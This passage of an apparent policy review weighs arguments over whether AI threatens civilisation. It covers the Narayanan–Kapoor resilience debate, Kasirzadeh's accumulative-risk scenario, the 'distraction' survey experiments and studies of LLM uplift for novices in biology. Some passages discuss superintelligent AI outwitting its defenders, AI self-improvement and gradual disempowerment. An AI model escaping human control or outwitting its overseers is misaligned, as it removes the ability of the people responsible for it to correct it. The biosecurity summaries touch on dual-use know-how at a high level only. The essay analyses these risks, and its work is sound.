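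The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, finds the link between openness and resilience unconvincing. In its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues ask whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more quickly in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The answer is obviously the banks, but the failure of one of those few banks would do much more damage, so the example doesn't settle whether a society should worry more about losing control or about depending on too few companies. The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Alexander and colleagues describe Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", and both groups support transparency requirements and incident reporting.

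The two approaches are nearly the same for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor write that terrorists will probably find some use for LLMs, but that this makes bioterrorism no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk, since dangerous information is already online. They would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which is itself nonproliferation and resembles Bostrom's proposal for DNA suppliers. They oppose restricting the AI model, which anyone can copy, when there is something physical to restrict instead. This seems sensible, although it leaves biosecurity dependent on chokepoints too, and a single DNA supplier that does not screen its orders could be enough for an attacker.

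### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson tests the argument sympathetically in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), calling the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he has seen about AI. He agrees that the economy looks much as it would with any new general-purpose technology, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. He also accepts that new technologies usually go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, as happened with American meatpacking and coal mining.

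Thompson is much more worried about safety. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that every general-purpose technology brings dangers that are hard to predict from earlier ones, and that AI is "abnormal" even among them because its dangers emerge without its developers knowing about them. Carmakers, by contrast, know what they are building. Thompson also describes the fear that AI will start to improve itself, and notes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He thinks that if AI is abnormal, the government may have to make extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous.

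Ethan Zuckerman made a milder version of this point in Prospect in June 2025. He was "deeply sympathetic" to Narayanan and Kapoor but worried that the word "normal" implies AI behaves in understandable ways. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had malfunctioned for about 24 hours, bringing up South African politics in reply to unrelated questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered Thompson within weeks. They complained that he leaves "extraordinary" vague, and proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

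- It is precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm, especially when less restrictive measures could deal with the risk.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

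An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before a model's release fairly mild and call export controls on chips "modest". Requiring a licence for each new model would be much more extraordinary, as would banning open-weight models. A real case soon followed in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. This put the burden on the developer and relied on executive power.

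The two sides disagree less than they appear to on Thompson's main point, that the dangers are unforeseen. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in AI as Normal Technology that the effects of AI on society are hard to predict, and that the harm some chatbots did to users' mental health had surprised most observers. They see this uncertainty as a reason to prefer resilience, which can help against dangers that nobody has predicted. Thompson sees it as a reason to stop some products from reaching the public. Testing models before release would serve both aims, because it is one of the few ways to find an unforeseen ability before millions of people have it.

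### What past restrictions cost

Narayanan and Kapoor use three historical cases to show how expensive extraordinary interventions can be.

Their first example is nuclear nonproliferation, which has required the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They accept that nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable, because the material for a bomb is hard to get. But they argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and that rivals can match the leading models within months. AI will also not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so a government that took control of it might claim the same powers over later ones.

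The US government also tried to restrict encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages from the police. They imposed export controls, proposed a "backdoor" that would let the government read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

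The remaining case began in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, when Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample, in which Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

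The encryption and bomb-making cases show that governments can overreact to a new technology and that a narrower law may be enough. They are weaker evidence about civilisational threats. Encryption can hide a criminal's messages, and bomb-making instructions can help someone destroy a building, but neither could start a pandemic. Lawmakers could therefore learn from experience whether they had been too permissive without risking a catastrophe on that scale. Of the three technologies, only nuclear weapons could plausibly destroy a civilisation, and there governments chose nonproliferation, accepted the enormous burden it involved and largely succeeded. A supporter of Thompson could fairly call this the most relevant precedent.

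Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that copying the nuclear policy would not work for AI. But they concede that even a few months' delay could help if defenders used the time well. In that case restrictions and resilience complement each other, and it makes sense to judge any delay by how many hospitals, power companies and software makers could protect themselves before it ended.

### What the argument leaves out

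Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper study. This is a large omission in assessing whether AI-enabled violence threatens civilisation, since states have far more destructive power than criminals. AI Futures Project says the omission also weakens their analysis of civilian AI. Armed forces buy their most advanced AI from companies such as OpenAI and Google, so a government that fears falling behind a military rival has a reason not to regulate those companies strictly.

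Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise a smooth transition. In the early years of the internet, they write, attackers briefly had an overwhelming advantage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders recovered by improving browsers and operating systems and by paying people who reported flaws, but in the meantime worms did billions of dollars' worth of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

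Narayanan and Kapoor's most damaging admission is that the US federal government is not known for being good at the work resilience requires. Many agencies have to cooperate, spend money and share information over years, but too many people can block a decision, and procedures have piled up over decades. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, since a president can do it alone, and it has the moral appeal of holding those who create the risk responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and warn that they will otherwise end up taking more burdensome and less effective measures.

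The case for existing institutions therefore depends on governments preparing for the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions could manage the risks of misuse, but they openly doubt that the US government is preparing to. Their doubt is surprisingly close to Suleyman's view that weak states may be unable to do what the technology requires.

### Other reasons to resist special rules

Some sceptics would reject Thompson's conclusion even if he were right that AI is abnormal. Arkoudas argues in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that even if AI differs radically from ordinary software, it doesn't follow that AI needs heavier regulation. A regulator would still have to say which right or harm is at stake, in what setting, and what trade-offs are acceptable to prevent the harm. These are good questions to ask about any proposed rule, though they are easier to answer for a rule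 against helping people make pandemic pathogens than for most others.

Others worry mainly about the regulation itself. The newsletter Faster, Please!'s *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* cites the National Environmental Policy Act, passed in the US in 1970, as a law whose unintended harm proved very hard to undo. It contrasts this with the 1990s, when Washington mostly left the internet alone. The policy analyst Adam Thierer points out that America never created a "Federal Computer Commission" and relied on laws and agencies that long predated computing. Narayanan and Kapoor are more critical of that history, citing social media as a case where market forces were probably not enough to protect the public and regulators were slow to act.

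### If the first attack is large enough

Resilience usually improves through experience. Email filters, for example, got better because engineers kept studying the phishing messages that criminals kept sending. A society cannot learn this way from an event that destroys it. AI Futures Project fears that people will get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

Alexander and colleagues are writing about superintelligent AI, and they illustrate the problem with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals, but nothing you do to your computer will save you from Mossad. They argue that defences designed for phishing would similarly fail against an AI much more capable than its opponents, and that the only safe course is to make sure no such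 AI wants to harm people.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience includes measures that work before the first attack, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. AI as Normal Technology also argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They think a society that relied on nonproliferation would suffer more damage if that policy failed or, as they put it, "when the dam eventually breaks".

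Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is fairly persuasive for pandemics. Even a very contagious disease takes weeks or months to spread around the world, so a prepared society would have time after a first attack to isolate the sick, distribute masks and develop a vaccine. But this depends on governments having built these defences in advance, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments have invested far too little in them. The reply is weaker against an AI that could outwit the people running the defences, because the outside limits on its power are largely human decisions about what to let it do.

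### The technologies we survived

Survivorship bias also weakens arguments from history. *AI risk and survivorship bias* criticises the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen for reasoning that because people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, they are probably overestimating those of AI. All the examples in that argument turned out to be safe, but if one had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be alive to cite it.

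A made-up example shows how misleading the record could be. If 100 civilisations each invented ten technologies, and each technology had a 10% chance of destroying its inventors, about 35 civilisations would survive all ten. Historians in those 35 would find that their ancestors had worried ten times and been wrong every time, and they couldn't tell from that record how lucky they had been.

The objection applies less directly to Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe how companies and regulators reduced particular harms rather than arguing that past fears were foolish. Those methods may well work again. They also discuss failures, such as social media. Survivors can learn something about danger from disasters that fell short of destroying them. Nuclear weapons have a frightening record of near misses and electricity does not, which matches most people's view of how dangerous each is. Still,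 electricity, cars and the internet never gave one small group the ability to kill a large part of humanity. If AI does, we can learn little from the history of those technologies about how the first such group would behave.

### Forecasts that have aged badly

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions based on their view. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought humans were already close to the best possible performance at both. Alexander and colleagues replied that somebody in 1980 might have said the same about professional pundits, before researchers found ordinary people who forecast much better.

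The forecasting prediction now looks doubtful. The platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In spring 2025, around the time the essay appeared, the humans led by about 20 points per question. Ben Wilson reported in December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that they led by 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The prediction still stands, because AI has yet to beat the professionals clearly. But the gap closed in about a year, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at a tie.

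Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly defended their prediction in AI as Normal Technology. They said they never treated human ability as fixed, and that better AI would also help human forecasters who used it as a tool. This is true, but it makes the prediction hard to disprove, since any improvement in AI could also improve the forecasts of people using it. It would be more useful to test whether a person with an AI forecasts better than the same AI alone.

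Persuasion is harder to judge because most experiments require little sacrifice from participants. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a study in which the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, something many people do without persuasion. That is very different from being talked into a dangerous act against one's own interests.

These predictions matter for safety because Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is much easier to control if it never becomes meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. Their phishing argument doesn't depend on this assumption, but their confidence about highly capable AI would be harder to justify without it. Another of their judgements has proved even less accurate. In September 2025 they still thought that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but by December 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and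 doing a growing share of their research. People still direct that work, so it is not yet the self-sustaining loop that Thompson describes, but it is much closer to one than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

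## The view that many smaller harms could add up to a collapse

On the third view, many smaller harms from AI could together weaken the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build. Societies could then be unable to cope with a shock they would once have survived.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the fullest statement of this view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the usual fear "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In "accumulative" risk, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The disruptions she describes are mostly what other writers call the social or ethical risks of AI, such as manipulation,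 surveillance and job losses. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that such harms could make other existential risks worse.

### How small harms could combine

Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one part, spreads along the connections and grows as each failure causes others. The loss of one power station, for example, can black out a whole grid. Past a certain threshold, the system changes abruptly.

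Institutions are connected because they limit the damage from each other's failures. Suppose that criminals clone the voices of a bank's staff so often that customers stop believing genuine calls. Hackers then shut down a payment network. The bank tells its customers that their savings are safe, but few believe it. So many withdraw their money that the bank fails, though it could have survived the outage alone. The fraud made a separate cyberattack more damaging because it had already weakened the trust that the bank needed to reassure its customers.

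Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a shock becomes a catastrophe only if four independent safeguards all fail. If each fails 10% of the time, one shock in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe. If fraud, distrust and other smaller harms raise each failure rate to 50%, one in 16 does. Catastrophe is then 625 times as likely, even though shocks are no more common. Real safeguards are also more likely to fail together because they depend on each other, and police, banks and hospitals all need electricity.

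The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the 2008 financial crisis as an example in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Banks had been reducing their cash reserves for decades before the crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system looked sound and nothing prompted stricter rules until reserves were too low. This is good evidence that small harms can build up into a crisis, but weaker evidence that they can cause a permanent collapse, because governments rescued the banks and economies recovered. A crisis of this kind could threaten civilisation only if the institutions that would normally step in were failing too.

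Suleyman similarly expects the new technologies to "amplify societal fragility". He mainly worries that weakened states could no longer contain AI, whereas Kasirzadeh thinks the weakening could itself lead to the catastrophe.

### Kasirzadeh's scenario

Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040 and calls it "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for the harms it combines, which are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

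By then, AI assistants advise people on most decisions, and fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. People cannot even be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals have taken over household devices such as refrigerators and use them to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to make pathogens deadlier. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian states do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology and finance.

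The catastrophe then unfolds in this order:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and leaves billions of people in the dark.
2. Financial markets, which AI trading systems had already made unstable, collapse.
3. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Small errors in other AI systems get worse in the turmoil, and healthcare and communications begin to fail.
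5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, some of them fought with AI weapons.
7. So many systems have failed together that civilisation may never recover.

Each link is plausible, but the scenario is an odd illustration of the theory. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that a weakened world could fall to a "modest perturbation", but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A severe storm or the failure of one large bank would have been a better example. The pathogens are perhaps the most dangerous thing in this imagined world, but they play no part in its collapse.

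Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that separate evidence is needed for the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover. Kasirzadeh's argument is least developed on the last of these. Kasirzadeh describes the spread in detail but says little about why the survivors could not rebuild, even over decades.

In a related account, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) fear that AI will replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer need them and stop serving their interests. Society might remain well organised throughout, in which case the outcome would fall outside this report's definition of a civilisational threat, although many people would consider it just as bad.

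### Would societies adapt?

Kasirzadeh addresses the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the same connections also carried vaccines and financial help, and most of the damage was temporary. Connections are most dangerous when every region is in trouble at once and none can help the others.

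Jedlička's broader criticism, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. History suggests that people fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Societies are also unlikely to all weaken at the same pace. The European Union's social protections, for example, may help it absorb job losses.

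Jedlička slightly overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulating risk includes dips for local recoveries, and she writes that a society's ability to correct itself shrinks as the damage mounts. He is right, though, that she barely considers organised resistance. He himself expects serious, possibly violent, conflict over AI, and warns that earlier escapes from dangerous technologies do not guarantee another. A violent backlash could slow AI down, or it could add to the harms Kasirzadeh describes.

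Whether adaptation is enough depends largely on how fast it happens. If AI brings new kinds of fraud faster than banks and courts can respond, the damage accumulates even though they are adapting.

### Could anyone test it?

The theory's main weakness is that almost any harm can count as a step towards collapse. A wave of fraud, rising unemployment or a new surveillance law would each seem to confirm it, and a good year could be explained as a temporary recovery. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would cause a collapse. In a footnote she lists what would help to set a threshold, including historical precedents and expert opinion, but she leaves the value for other work.

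She replies that complexity is an advantage, because a theory that takes it into account can guide the search for early warning signs. She wants researchers to monitor how harms combine and to simulate this on computers. That is a sensible research programme, but so far it provides no evidence that the world is approaching a threshold.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, are more careful. They study what repeated use of AI does to people and institutions, and require researchers to specify a bad outcome before looking for its cause. They also explain that gradual harm is easy to miss because there is no single event to investigate, causes are hard to separate, and an average can hide a badly affected minority. For example, a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every day may be lonely because of it, or may use it because they are lonely.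 Li and colleagues are right that these difficulties are not evidence against the risk, but the difficulties are not evidence for it either.

Vredenburgh's more practical answer draws on the stress tests that central banks have used since 2008 to estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. A similar test could estimate how long a hospital or a water company would keep working without its computer network. Such tests could show whether particular institutions are getting weaker, though they would not reveal a threshold for civilisation as a whole. If Kasirzadeh is right, then as harm from AI accumulates, societies should also take longer to recover from shocks of the same size. If recovery times stay level or fall, that would be evidence against her view.

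Even with good measurements, governments might find it hard to act. As Vredenburgh points out, each new use of AI adds very little risk and may bring a clear benefit, so a regulator who judges one decision at a time will approve them all. The regulator would see the danger only by considering the decisions together.

Kasirzadeh concludes that the two kinds of risk need different remedies. She favours central, international control of the most advanced AI, much like nuclear nonproliferation, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. This network is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience. She also hopes to reconcile people who worry about catastrophe with those who worry about the harm AI does today, since on her account preventing today's harms helps to prevent catastrophe.

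### The charge that talk of catastrophe distracts

Several prominent AI ethics researchers see present harms and catastrophic risks as competing concerns. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*: "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

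That August, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna repeated the charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography "the real threat of artificial intelligence". *Nature*'s editors, quoted in Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar*, wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". By May 2026 Bender was making the same criticism of AI companies' own warnings. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies tell people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour.

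The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly about what matters and partly about cause and effect. Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, question the causal part. For instance, critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but in their view ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, that would not show that anyone paid less attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from those harms.

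Two of the harms that Gebru and colleagues name, synthetic media and concentrated power, are also part of Kasirzadeh's scenario. If she is right, even somebody who cared only about catastrophe would be wrong to neglect them. That strengthens the case for dealing with present harms, but it doesn't show that talk of catastrophe causes people to neglect them.

### What the experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*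 so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The existential headlines worked as expected on fears of catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. They changed as follows:

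| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened, 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

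Only the first figure, a small rise in concern, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not reappear in the larger June experiment, so it may well have been due to chance. People in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

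This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, whereas a legislature has to choose, because an hour of committee time or a specialist's salary spent on one subject is not available for another. Lobbyists, party leaders and expert advisers also influence legislators, and a survey of the public cannot measure that influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Hoes was more cautious than her paper's title when she told the University of Zurich, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term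 risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

Some legislators have taken up the critics' argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe. To find out whether these fears do distract policymakers, researchers would have to compare hearings, bills and budgets before and after surges of attention to extinction, and separate the effect of that attention from the effect of progress in AI.

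## Does AI make biological attacks easier to carry out?

Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse begins with a cyberattack, but people who fear for civilisation usually worry more about disease. A contagious pathogen copies itself in the people it infects, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the first few cases. A drone explodes only once, and a false story has to persuade each new reader. Some computer worms also copy themselves, but engineers can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and has to be given to people one at a time.

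If every infected person infected two others within a week, one case would lead to about a million new cases in the twentieth week and a billion in the thirtieth. Real epidemics slow down sooner, because people keep apart, become immune or receive vaccines. Still, growth like this means a small group could conceivably do worldwide damage with a disease. Anthropic prioritises biological risk because of its "high consequences and increasing plausibility".

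Most biological weapons don't spread from person to person. Anthrax hardly ever does, and a toxin harms only the people it reaches, so an attack with either would probably be a disaster from which society would recover. AI threatens civilisation through biology only if it helps somebody release a contagious, deadly disease that spreads faster than society can respond. No trial could ethically test that. Existing trials measure only how far people get with AI on harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work.

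### Knowledge, materials, skill and intent

An attacker has to know what to do, obtain the organism and equipment, have the practical skill to do the work, and want to cause harm. AI affects some of these requirements more than others. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that much biological work needs only common laboratory equipment. They think untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. Much of that skill is tacit, such as recognising healthy cells or keeping a sample clean.

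The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before it turned to nerve agents. It had money, property and members with scientific training, and in the early 1990s it made several attempts to spread bacteria or a bacterial toxin in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. In 1993 it released a practically harmless strain of anthrax that vets used as a vaccine. The cult clearly had the intent and some of the knowledge, but it lacked the right materials and skill, and apparently had nobody who could tell it what it was doing wrong. An LLM might now supply some of that advice, which is why people on both sides of the debate cite this case.

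The best-known biological attack that succeeded was far less ambitious. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in September 1984. About 750 people fell ill and none died.

After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers. The programme showed that a state could overcome the barriers of knowledge, materials and skill, but only with a large budget and many years of work. Most of its staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only when they were promoted to an inner circle.

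An LLM provides knowledge. It may also convey some tacit skill, for example by suggesting why an experiment failed based on a photograph. It helps less with getting materials, since the attacker still has to obtain them from somebody, and DNA suppliers can check what people order. Nobody has shown that LLMs make many people want to start an epidemic.

### What the models know

Researchers tested knowledge first because it is cheap to test. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that come up in virus laboratories. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a version of the test on which experts had averaged 22%, and the model scored 57%. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 56%, although Anthropic considered it a more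 worrying model. The test showed that models had overtaken experts, but it is now of little use for comparing leading models.

A model's score also doesn't show what a person can do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use the leading models of mid-2025, and the others only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

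LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. On the virology test, novices with LLMs scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and experts with only the internet 22%. The comparison with experts is a little unfair, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

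The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the models alone scored 49%, while novices who used them scored 25%. Many of the novices evidently asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

The one exception was a long virology problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper it was based on. The group without LLMs scored 58% and the group with them 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the LLMs' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the key source. The result is a little uncertain, since some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of the LLMs' benefit on other problems came from helping participants find the relevant literature quickly.

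Nobody in Zhang and colleagues' study did any laboratory work, so their suggestion that LLMs may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge goes beyond their evidence.

### What novices can do in a laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

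The pilot had too few participants for this apparently large effect to mean much. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Scientists also helped participants who got stuck. The pilot's observations are more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could speak and use video, kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The later version stopped doing this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

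Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 novices the use of a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with filters for dangerous content switched off. Everyone received training in safety and in using LLMs, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to work out the methods, pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones, and try again when they failed. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

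The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial could not reproduce by itself. Three of the five tasks formed the core. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the completion rate for each:

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
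| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with LLMs finished all the core tasks, as did five people without them. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 40% of people with LLMs and 19% of those without would finish. The experts and successful forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%. The researchers and the people they surveyed had all underestimated how hard the work would be and overestimated how much LLMs would help.

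LLMs did seem to help with parts of the work. People who used them successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the LLM group was ahead on 21 of them. They also combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that LLMs make a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs therefore probably helped a little, though they may have had no effect, and they are unlikely to have tripled a novice's chances.

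Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices could not always tell.

Talent may have mattered more than technology. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about two people in each group would have finished the core tasks. Twice as many did, which suggests that a few able people did well at everything. We can learn little about such people from an average over 153 volunteers, and an organised group would try to recruit them.

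The trial is also evidence against treating tacit skill as a single barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because beginners usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, presumably with help from videos. Even so, about 94% of participants could not finish the core tasks, despite having an equipped laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would also have to set up the laboratory, make a more difficult virus and keep the work secret, but could spend more than 156 hours on it.

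### Why the results fit together

The threefold gain on a computer is consistent with almost no gain in the laboratory because the studies measured different barriers. Zhang and colleagues asked hard questions whose answers were difficult to find online. Hong and colleagues set standard tasks, and both groups had eight weeks to look up well-known methods. Most of these participants were probably held back by something other than a lack of information, so better information could not help them much.

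Smaller trials by AI companies and researchers show a similar split. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them. Two trials from 2024 found no significant uplift. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, a written exercise on acquiring a biological weapon, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who didn't. A laboratory trial that Anthropic published the same year found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants.

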